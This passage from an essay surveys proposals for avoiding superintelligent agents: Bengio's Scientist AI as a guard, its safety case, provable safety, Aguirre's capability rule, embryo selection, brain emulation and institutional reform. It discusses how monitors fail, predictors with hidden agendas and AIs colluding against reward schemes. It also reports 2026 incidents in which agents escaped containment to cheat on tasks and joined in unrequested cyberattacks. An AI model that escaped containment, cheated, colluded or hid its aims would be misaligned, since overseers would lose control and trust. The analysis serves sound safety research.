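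Because people lie, make mistakes and have aims of their own, the designers of an honest machine would label most human writing in its data as claims. They would record that "this author wrote that the drug works", and the machine would estimate separately how likely the drug is to work. The machine would keep no memory from one question to the next. People could ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, which would remove any chance of its forecast swaying an election.

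Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and its training would never reward or penalize it for what happens after it gives an answer. By contrast, developers who train a chatbot on users' approval teach it to flatter, because flattery wins approval.

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build this system. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million, and Bengio hoped to demonstrate the method well enough that donors, governments or AI companies would pay for a full-sized version. That version would have to be large because Bengio thinks a guard must be at least as intelligent as the agent it watches. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale. In late November 2026,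 LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no released model, and it still described guarding other systems as a use the group expects for Scientist AI.

### One decision, from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent runs a city's waterworks and wants to install new control software that it wrote itself. Scientist AI must first estimate the chance that the software will poison people. Its world model generates three theories about what the software will do. The numbers in this example are invented.

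| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as described | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| A bug sometimes silences an alarm | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Hidden code gives the agent secret control of the pumps | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| All three | 100% | | 0.554% |

If the city accepts a risk of at most 0.1%, the guard blocks the installation. About 90% of the risk comes from a theory that is probably false, so a guard that used only the most likely theory would have approved it.

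Now suppose the world model never generated the hidden-code theory. The other two theories share its weight, and the estimate falls to about 0.055%, a tenth of what it should be. The guard then approves the same software, even though the machine answered honestly and its arithmetic was correct.

Bengio and colleagues would add a margin for error. If tests showed that the true risk could be twice the estimate, the guard would treat 0.055% as 0.11% and block the software after all. A margin like this works for errors that engineers can measure, such as slightly wrong weights, but it is much less reliable when a theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which can never show that every mountain has been found. They would at least give the machine every theory that human scientists have proposed, though that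 would help less against a trick that another AI had just invented.

The guard's estimate also depends on what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues want the guard to consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and estimate the chance that an action breaks the rule under at least one of them. On a stricter reading, secret control of the pumps might be a violation even if the agent never used it. The hidden code would then contribute its full 1%, bringing the total to about 1.05%.

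A fixed limit can also block improvements. If the old software has a 2% chance of poisoning people, the new software is much safer but still exceeds the 0.1% limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. The guard refuses when acting would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), by more than a set amount. Suppose the limit allows the odds to double, and keeping the old software carries a risk of 0.05%. With all three theories, the new software makes the odds of harm about 11 times as high, so the guard refuses. If the hidden-code theory is left out, the odds are only 1.1 times as high, so the guard approves. Comparing the risks is a better rule than a fixed limit, but it doesn't solve the problem of a missing theory.

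Small risks also add up over many actions, as they do for police who have to stop every dangerous group. A guard against the end of the world would have to keep the risk from each action far below 0.1%, and nobody could check such small probabilities against experience.

### What the safety case proves

The 2026 paper is mainly about a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor with aims of its own, which approves harmful actions to further them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions:

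P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require many false answers that fit together. If a plot needed 30 false approvals, and a predictor picked at random had a 50% chance of giving each one, about one predictor in a billion would give all 30 (0.5³⁰). If training made such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most about one in a million.

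But nobody has measured C or R in a real system. The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that the 30 errors are independent. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate any danger that involves computers, could cause all of them. Bengio and colleagues answer that nothing in training favours such flaws, since it never rewards a predictor for the results of its answers. That is a good reason to expect fewer schemers than ordinary training produces, but it doesn't establish how many fewer.

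LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls its result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. The case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant dangers. It therefore does not rule out the failure at the waterworks.

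### Many services, or a mathematical proof

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way to do without a superintelligent agent. Under his proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, people would use many AI services, each with a limited job, budget and deadline. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third look for faults in the designs. Some services would develop new services, so AI could keep improving. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligence could, but no single system would have long-term plans for the world.

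People would stay in control by deciding which jobs to order, and could have services from rival developers check one another. But these safeguards do little if the services pass work among themselves without a person in between. A chain of services that accepts the order "raise this company's profits" and arranges everything else is effectively an agent. The industry has also moved away from the arrangement Drexler described. By 2026, the most capable systems are general models that companies use for almost any job. Drexler's arrangement may still be possible, but somebody would have to insist on it.

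Another proposal is to require proof that an AI is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which results are unacceptable, and a verifier proves either that the AI meets the specification or that its chance of failing is below some limit. A simple program can check a finished proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

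Aguirre supports this approach in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones, perhaps including AI itself. Since AI is now very good at mathematics, finding the proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle.

Getting the world model right will be harder. A proof that a drone stays inside its boundary in winds of up to 60 kilometres an hour does not apply in a wind of 90. An off switch is easier, because engineers can prove that a signal stops a program without modelling anything outside the computer. But such a proof does not cover the case where the program persuades the operator not to send the signal.

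Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. The programme aimed at particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers can say fairly exactly what must never happen. Nobody has a comparable specification for "do not endanger humanity".

### Aguirre's rule

Aguirre offers a simpler test, based on three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Under this test, people may build systems that are high in one or two of these, but not all three.

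| High in | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least worrying |
| Generality | A small language model | Among the least worrying |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Among the least worrying |
| Generality and intelligence | An oracle that answers any question | More useful, riskier, and a major effort to manage |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A car that drives itself better than people can | More useful, riskier, and a major effort to manage |
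| All three | A superintelligent agent | Forbidden |

Scientist AI passes the test because it lacks autonomy, and Drexler's services pass because each lacks generality. Aguirre would also allow people to combine tools into a general and highly capable system, as long as no part of it approaches general human-level AI and people strictly control the whole system.

Aguirre's rule is hard to apply because people can easily add autonomy to a system. A short program can query an oracle for the next action, carry it out, report the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues warn that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way. A law based on the rule would therefore have to cover how people use a system as well as how they build it.

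Aguirre claims that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. Narrow systems already beat people at many tasks, including some kinds of scientific prediction. The world also has millions of talented scientists and engineers, and Aguirre would rather give them better tools than build a million digital replacements. This argument is most convincing in fields such as medicine, where laboratory work and patient trials take years however quickly somebody has the idea. It is less convincing in software, where AI agents already do work that would take people far longer. Nobody has measured how much of AI's total benefit tools could provide, so the claim that they could provide almost all of it is a guess.

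Tools would bring their own dangers. They could help a criminal design a chemical weapon or put many people out of work. Aguirre wants strict limits on which models companies may release for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. Aguirre thinks that with such limits, tools are probably manageable as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. AI is already well beyond that level, so this conclusion does not apply to the tools people have now.

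### Could a predictor turn into an agent?

One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thinks Bengio's team draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents. A model that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays whichever move it rates highest. A very capable predictor would probably also form theories about itself and its place in the world. If several world models fitted the data equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers, the machine might have some freedom to choose between them, perhaps without people ever noticing.

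Another participant, who offered a case for the design, replied that whether a system becomes an agent depends on how developers train it. At one extreme, they might reward it for a company's share price over several years, while it takes many actions every second. That would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, because only a system that acts effectively to raise the price would do well. At the other extreme, they might score each answer on its own, regardless of its consequences. An agent might still emerge by accident, but this is much less likely. An agent adjusts its output to achieve its goal, even when people try to prevent that result, whereas an oracle's answer should stay the same whatever people plan to do with it.

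This is a good reply to the chess example, and the critic agreed that Bengio's proposals probably do push away from agency. A third reader suggested that if this kind of training needs much more compute to reach the same ability, the extra compute might bring some of the agency back. Nobody in the discussion knew which effect would be larger.

Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a theory in the world model might contain a hidden agenda. They argue that the preference for simpler theories makes this less likely, because even ten extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024. Plotting would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. The simplicity argument is weaker than it looks, because a good world model already has to describe how people and other AIs plot. The agenda might then need only a few extra bits to connect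 that knowledge to the machine's own answers.

A predictor can also be dangerous without goals of its own. If somebody asks what a brilliant terrorist would do next, an accurate answer would be a plan for an attack. The designers would therefore use a second copy of Scientist AI to check the first copy's answers. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepted that such a system might withhold what it knows, but argued that it would not lie. It could still be a safe guard if operators treated any uncertain answer as a refusal, although it would then also block many harmless actions.

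### Buyers want agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents in the market for two reasons. First, tools cost more to use because they have to wait for a person to read their advice and act on it. If a system proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends five minutes on each, checking them takes 83 hours a day, the work of about ten full-time employees. Second, an agent can choose what to read, which experiment to run and where to use its computing time, so it will learn and reason better than a system that takes whatever people give it. An agent may therefore beat a tool even at giving advice.

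Events have mostly supported Gwern's argument. AI agents were doing much of Anthropic's research by September 2026, and Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories prefer agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Safety problems have not reversed this trend. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

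An automatic guard could remove most of the cost of human checking, so Scientist AI may be easier to sell as an addition to agents than as a replacement for them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio has since extended the design and believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that Scientist AI may come too late because frontier AI is advancing quickly and is expensive to match.

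The extension would be a major advance if it worked, but a superintelligent version, like a safe Nanny, would be close to what Hobson excluded. The published safety case covers only the predictor, so anyone who wants the agent still has to show that it is safe.

Governments could instead make agents less attractive, for instance through the strict liability that Aguirre proposes for systems with all three properties. Suppose an agent earns a company $10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $20 billion of damage. Liability costs the company $20 million a year on average, so it should choose the tool. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, its expected cost is only $5 million a year, and the agent is again more profitable than the tool. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the damage the company couldn't pay for, but not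 human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payment.

### When somebody builds an agent anyway

A guard protects people only from the systems it is attached to. Suppose 100 developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. With no guards, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% a year. If 95 of the developers install a perfect guard, it falls to about 5% a year, but over 20 years the chance that at least one of the other five causes a catastrophe is still 63%.

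Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions are not enough without laws and international treaties. They also suggest that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, because treaties can reduce the danger but not remove it. One use they propose for Scientist AI is to find out whether anyone can build such a defender safely. If someone can, Scientist AI would be part of a delay before the defender is built, and it would lead to a future that Hobson set aside.

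Predictors could still make a ban easier to agree on and enforce. Bengio and colleagues hope countries will accept limits on dangerous AI more readily if they can get many of the benefits safely. Governments could also refuse to license any agent that lacked an approved guard. An honest predictor might help inspectors by estimating the chance that a data centre's records conceal a forbidden training run. Two rival governments might accept its estimate if each could examine how the other had trained it.

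But a predictor that is good at science in general would also be good at AI research. Its users could ask it which new methods were likely to cut the compute needed for a dangerous system, and the answers could shorten the time that any compute cap stays effective. A responsible owner could block such questions, but someone who stole the predictor would not, and could also turn it into an agent. Predictors therefore need tighter security as they become more capable.

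How much this would achieve without a law depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from careful companies that make mistakes, a cheap and reliable guard might remove most of it, because those companies would want one. Companies that cut corners to keep up with rivals would probably need liability or licensing to make them use it. Neither liability nor licensing would stop a government that thinks superintelligence will win it a war, or a group that hides its work. Predictors can help inspectors and police choose where to look for such projects, but somebody still needs the power to go in and switch the machines off.

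## Could more capable people and institutions do the job?

Whoever can switch off dangerous machines must also use that power well for as long as the danger lasts. Some proposals therefore aim to improve the people in charge by raising human intelligence, copying able minds into computers, or helping whole societies reason and cooperate better.

### A hundred thousand von Neumanns

The world government that Dai suggested to Hobson grew out of an older proposal, Dai's *Modest Superintelligences* (2012). Dai supposed that no machine could rapidly improve itself, and asked what people could build anyway. The plan has three stages:

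1. 100,000 clones with the intelligence of the mathematician John von Neumann, educated and indoctrinated from birth to work together towards a goal.
2. 10 billion whole brain emulations of von Neumann, each running at ten times human speed.
3. 10²⁰ emulations, each running at a thousand times human speed.

The clones' goal might be to build the second stage. Dai thought that a country with the clones would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable lead in whatever technology mattered most, and could use that lead to shape what followed. Dai put the cost at about $100 billion, or $10 million per clone, but at that price 100,000 clones would cost $1 trillion.

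Clones of von Neumann would probably be less impressive than he was. Suppose he was one in a billion, about six standard deviations above average (one standard deviation is 15 IQ points), and genes explain half of the variation in intelligence. A typical clone would then be three standard deviations above average, with an IQ of 145. About one person in 740 has an IQ at least that high, so the world already has around 11 million such people. The clones would do better if money can buy a much better upbringing or if genes matter more. If genes explain 80% of the variation, a typical clone would have an IQ of 172.

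Those 11 million people lack a common purpose. Dai expected clones of one person, raised alike, to share values and so cooperate unusually well. One reader thought that reliably indoctrinating them sounded more fantastical than making them intelligent, and another found the plan rather totalitarian. Somebody would also have to choose the goal decades before anyone could see how the clones turned out. The clones might decide that only their own wishes counted, though one participant was not sure that would be worse than following everybody's wishes.

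### What embryo selection can do in 2026

Nobody can clone people safely, but parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already choose among embryos by their predicted intelligence. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly:

gain = k × r × 15 / √2

Here k is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score is above the average (1.54 for ten embryos), and r is the correlation between the score and intelligence. The √2 appears because siblings differ less than strangers do.

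Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimated the gains if scientists knew all the relevant genetic variants. The American company Nucleus Genomics announced a less predictive score in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), that score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, so r is about 0.44. The table applies the formula to both cases.

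| Embryos to choose from | IQ gain with all relevant variants known (2014 assumption) | IQ gain with the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

The 14 IQ points that Nucleus advertises for ten embryos are the difference between the best and the worst. In its white paper, Nucleus estimates the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points, more than double what researchers estimated in 2019. The advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately pick the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The main American body for fertility doctors says nobody should use such screening clinically yet.

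These disputes matter a great deal to parents but little to Hobson's question, because nobody claims a gain large enough to produce a new kind of statesman. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, allows a gain of up to 6 points with ten embryos. Using more embryos adds little, and *How to Make Superbabies*, which is enthusiastic about enhancement, concludes that large gains need a different technique.

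Iterated embryo selection is the leading candidate. Scientists would turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, choose the best, and repeat. This could fit several generations of selection into a few years, with nobody born in between. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought eggs and sperm from stem cells could make very large changes possible.

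Nobody has yet had a child through iterated embryo selection. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median forecast for the first such birth was 2036. In various surveys, only 13–28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was also low at first, but it rose dramatically after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

### Children take decades to grow up

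The oldest known children from this kind of screening were just over five in 2025, and only hundreds of such children existed, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, and one born from laboratory-made eggs in 2036 will turn 25 in 2061. At the failure rates that Lifland's estimate implies, a ban starting now would have an 8–11% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3–5% chance of lasting 35.

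Few children would benefit at first. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 overview on Alexander's blog, reports that IVF accounts for 2–3% of American births. If all those children gained 7 points, the average for each year's births would rise by only 0.14–0.21 points.

In July 2026, a participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* asked Kokotajlo why Plan S, the halt, did not include enhancement. Kokotajlo answered that enhancement was one of several ways to prepare the world better, along with better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors. The participant thought enhancement was far more important than the others. If everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, the participant argued, people might never have noticed the danger of superintelligence, so people with IQs three standard deviations higher might see options that nobody can see now. The participant therefore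 saw enhancement as the purpose of the extra time, and compared the delay to a sensible person putting off an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

Kokotajlo had assumed the participant meant a small number of brilliant children. He replied that raising the whole population to that level was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI held for a century. Most parents would wait until the first enhanced children had grown up, so the change would take at least two generations.

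The numbers support Kokotajlo. At 7 points a generation, a gain of three standard deviations (45 points) would take more than six generations, or nearly 200 years, even if every couple took part and the gains kept adding up. Another participant thought more advanced reproductive genetics could very likely add two standard deviations in a single generation, and quite likely three to six. That would remove most of the technical delay, but parents would still need time to accept the technology. A ban would need an annual failure rate of no more than about 1% to have an even chance of lasting 60 years.

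Dai's plan needs only a small group, so it could work sooner, though still not before the 2050s. Enhancing adults would be faster, but no one knows how to do it. A co-author of a well-known proposal to edit adults' genes said in the same discussion that the proposal had been very over-optimistic and would need big breakthroughs. Brain implants look no more promising. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists substantial health risks among the reasons to doubt that implants would make anyone superintelligent.

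### Would smarter people hold back?

Kokotajlo also doubted whether enhanced people would want to wait. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are already extremely intelligent and are building the technology. He accepted that perfectly intelligent people would reach true beliefs about the danger, but thought it very unclear whether a modest increase in intelligence would help at all. The enhanced children might reach superintelligence faster instead. The participant replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who tried to build it.

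Having a majority of careful people may not be enough to prevent a dangerous AI. Suppose that only people at least four standard deviations above average in intelligence can build one, and that a fixed share of them would be reckless enough to do so. If everyone's intelligence rose by one standard deviation, about 43 times as many people would pass that threshold. The reckless share would have to fall by a factor of 43 just to keep the number of dangerous builders the same. There would also be 43 times as many people able to design good inspections, but inspectors would have to catch every attempt.

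Smarter people might therefore govern a ban better, but they would still need one. They might also solve alignment and build a friendly superintelligence, in which case enhancement would have supported a temporary ban rather than a permanent one.

### Copying minds instead of raising them

Brain emulation could make Dai's second stage possible without waiting for children. To emulate a brain, scientists would preserve it, image it in enough detail to see every connection, use the images to work out how each cell behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer.

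Imaging has come furthest. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about 500 million connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and over a million times the volume of that mouse sample.

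Between the complete brain maps of the worm and the fly, the number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.3 years. At that pace, the first complete map of a human brain would arrive around 2106. If AI helped laboratories double the number every year, the map could arrive in the 2040s, which would take no longer than raising enhanced children.

A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. The worm's wiring has been public for 40 years, yet nobody has reproduced its full range of behaviour on a computer. The diagram leaves out much of the information about how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the animal learns. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion also thought the hard part was capturing how neurons behave, and considered emulation much riskier than most other ways of increasing human intelligence.

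Emulations would also need a great deal of hardware. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom assumed, one emulation at normal speed would need 100 H100 chips running at peak performance. MIRI's draft treaty would let people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Dai's 10 billion emulations at ten times human speed would need 10²⁸ operations a second, about half a million times what 20 million H100s can do. Even if a brain performs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need 5,000 times what those chips can do. Inspectors would then have to find a forbidden training run among vastly more chips than exist today.

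Brain emulation is attractive because people could copy a mind they trust. Carl Shulman argued this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which Dai recommends. An organization could test one emulation in thousands of simulated situations, save the version that proved loyal, and fill every post with copies of it. Each copy could work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so none would have long to become disloyal. A copy that cared about the group more than itself might accept deletion. If two rival governments had both tested the same emulation, they might trust its copies to inspect both sides, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a treaty.

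Shulman also warned that such groups could override human values. Loyal copies would serve a dictator as effectively as they would enforce a treaty, and an upload that policed the world would raise the same problem.

Replacing the copies is essential because emulations run so fast. At a thousand times human speed, they live through a thousand years in one calendar year. If they had a 0.1% chance of abandoning the ban in each year they experienced, they would have only a 37% chance of keeping it through the calendar year. Fresh copies would avoid this drift, but they would lack whatever the old ones had learned.

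Partial success at brain emulation could be worse than failure. Researchers might work out how the brain learns before they could copy any particular person. A company could then build an AI that learned as humans do but without any person's values, a danger Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*. A ban would have to let scientists scan brains while stopping everyone from using some of their discoveries, and research that used those discoveries would be as hard to police as any other work on algorithms.

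### Better institutions

Institutions could improve sooner than people, since improving them doesn't require anyone to be born or have their brain scanned. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, argues that because almost nobody wants the world to end, people would end it only by reasoning badly, steering their institutions badly or failing to coordinate. Douglas thinks that a society above some threshold of ability at these things, perhaps a high one, could largely remove the danger it poses to itself. AI could help people reach that threshold by making negotiation and sensible decisions much easier, and by automating research in fields such as game theory.

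In the discussion, a participant said that Community Notes, on the social network X, was probably the most successful recent tool of this kind. It attaches a correction to a post only when users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful. This route fits Hobson's rules well, because people can build such tools without waiting for everyone's consent, and each one may make the next easier to adopt.

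A critic compared the idea to the internet, which people in 1980 would have expected to transform cooperation but which in practice did both good and harm. Douglas expects today's AI to do both too, but sees some advantages this time. The danger is more obvious, few people have power over AI, and the heads of AI companies have some fear of causing extinction. The work that may need the most advanced AI, such as international negotiation, also involves relatively few people.

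Another critic pointed out that institutions already behave better than many people expect AIs to. The US Federal Reserve has great power over the economy and uses it to pursue high employment and stable prices within the law. If an AI with the same power behaved as well, people would say somebody had solved alignment. Douglas agreed that the comparison is hard to make fairly, but thinks societies still have an alignment problem of their own. Governments need more power to stop dangerous projects, and voters more control over governments. A dictatorship would be the easy way to make a society coherent enough not to destroy itself.

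Better reasoning might not lead to restraint either. Douglas admits that some people would rather gamble on rapid progress in medicine than watch their families die. Bostrom's models show that this gamble can make sense for people who care mainly about those now alive. Even a wise society might therefore decide to build superintelligence, though it would probably take more care.

One reader doubted that any level of wisdom could end the danger permanently. Douglas agreed that the realistic aim is to reach a point from which people can keep solving new problems. Every generation would then have to maintain good institutions, a less secure position than the settled state Hobson had in mind.

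In July 2025 Douglas thought that Claude 4, then the current AI, might be good enough for tools that everyone has to use, and that the plan would fail if AI advanced too fast. AI has improved greatly since then. The US and China have begun to talk but have announced no limits on training, and 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* still describes the field as "not a mature area". Eighteen months is a short time to test the plan. It can start immediately, but if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, it will need a ban or a slowdown to give it time.

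*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which Ammann wrote with Claude Opus 4.5, sketches a future meant to avoid both domination by one power and gradual erosion through competition. These two aims are close to Hobson's two tests. The sketch assumes that AI advances gradually and that many powers keep pace with one another. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed casts some doubt on the first assumption.

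### Making the world harder to destroy

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023. People would speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone control over everybody else, instead of slowing all technology down. Examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines that laboratories can design quickly, and software that engineers have proved secure.

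Such defences can stop an engineered virus from spreading. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters and masks block 70% of transmission, each case leads to only 0.9 new ones on average and the outbreak dies out. Buterin made a similar argument against the "AI 2027" scenario in 2025, saying that a world with AI strong enough to design such a virus should also have much better medicine and sensors, so killing everyone would be harder than the scenario supposed.

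Defences also protect against human attackers, so they are worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives. But defenders have to prepare for particular attacks, and a superintelligence might find one that nobody had considered. Air filters would not help against an AI that took over robot factories or persuaded an army to obey it. Refitting buildings and replacing insecure software around the world would also take years.

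Besides defence, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, which would be a brief prevention regime. AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to favour one country.

### AIs that check one another

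AIs could also guard against each other. The science fiction writer David Brin argued in 2023 that people have always restrained powerful people by setting them against rivals, as courts do with opposing lawyers. AIs with separate, registered identities could compete for rewards by exposing one another's misconduct.

Whether a reward can persuade an AI to report a plot depends on what the AIs want. Suppose 100 AIs consider a plot that has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. If they would share the prize equally, each expects 5 (50% × 1,000 / 100), so any reward above 5 should persuade one of them to report the others. But if they all have the same goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, success gives each of them everything it wants. Each then values the plot at 500, and the reward has to be a hundred times larger.

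Rival AIs therefore make better guards than copies of one model, if their aims really differ. *AI 2040* includes deals that reward misaligned AIs for cooperating with people. A reader objected that rewarding only those AIs would give the others a reason to become less friendly, and one author replied that people should reward aligned AIs too. For the deals to work, the AIs must also believe that people will keep rewarding them after the danger has passed.

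A balance among AIs could begin as soon as companies deploy AIs from different developers, so it needs much less time than human enhancement. But it mainly protects the AIs that take part in it. If people can no longer contribute much, the AIs may find it easier to settle their disputes at people's expense, and competition could then take away human influence even if the AIs don't conspire to do so.

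### Is special prevention necessary?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary institutions can cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades as people redesigned factories and wrote safety rules. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products and customers must learn to use them, and both steps are slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

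Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that an AI becomes dangerous when people let it control important things without supervision, so they would focus on audits, access controls and monitoring. They prefer resilience to restricting who can have AI, because restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the few organizations still allowed to have AI. If they are right, a strict ban would do great harm to prevent something that was not going to happen.

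The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute this view, since people can check a proof without endangering anyone. Events inside AI companies are harder to reconcile with it. Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic in about 15 months, whereas electricity took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, correctly, that a software company using its own product faces unusually few obstacles. But a superintelligence would probably first appear inside such a company, and hospitals and power grids might still be adopting the previous generation of AI when it did.

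Their safety argument then depends on whether people could keep power from a system that wanted it. The agents that escaped their containment in 2026 show that an AI can sometimes get access nobody meant to give it, though they caused no catastrophe and better security might have stopped them.

Resilience is a sensible policy whoever is right, and governments can adopt much of it without a treaty. But resilience relies on learning from failures. Aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. People could learn to handle superintelligence in the same way only if its early accidents were small enough to survive.

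## Could a world without superintelligence stay good for millions of years?

Hobson asked for a future lasting a billion years or more, but even a 30-year ban would outlive many arms treaties. Even a tiny annual risk of failure adds up over time. To have an even chance of lasting n years, a regime must keep its annual failure rate to at most about 0.69 / n.

| Time to last | Highest annual failure rate for an even chance |
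|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion |

The annual risk of 8–10% implied by Lifland's estimate is more than a hundred million times too high for a world to stay good for a billion years. Nobody could check whether an institution was reliable enough, even by watching it for 5,000 years, about as long as people have kept written records. An institution with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would have a 61% chance of lasting that long, but practically no chance of lasting a million years.

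But the rate doesn't have to start that low. If it falls fast enough, the risks of all future years add up to a finite total, and the regime could last for ever. Suppose the rate starts at f a year and falls smoothly, halving every h years. The chance of never failing is then:

S = e^(−f × h / ln 2)

If the rate starts at 1% and halves every century, S is about 24%. About 97% of the total risk falls in the first five centuries, and after 24 centuries the rate is below 7 in 10 billion.

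| Starting rate | Halves every 10 years | Every 25 years | Every 50 years | Every 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 87% | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 8% a year (near Lifland's lower figure) | 32% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

A slower decline in risk may not be enough. Suppose the yearly risk of failure is one divided by the regime's age in years, so that it is 1% after a century and 0.1% after a millennium. That risk also falls for ever, but a regime that has lasted 100 years has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a million years and a 1 in 10 million chance of reaching a billion. If the risk stops falling at one in a million per year, the regime will last about another million years on average before it fails. A permanent ban therefore needs something that keeps making failure less likely.

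### Lock-in by machine

Advanced AI is the best-known candidate for keeping a society stable for that long. Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could make this the most important century in history relied on the idea that AI could keep a society stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his case for this idea was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it. The physicist Jess Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had used, later wrote a fuller account with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022).

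"AGI and Lock-In" argues that with AI able to do everything people can, an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

Human institutions change partly because their founders die and later officials read the founding documents differently. No document can cover every future question. An AI could hold a far more detailed record of what the founders wanted, and thousands of years later officials could run an unaltered copy and ask it about questions the documents don't cover.

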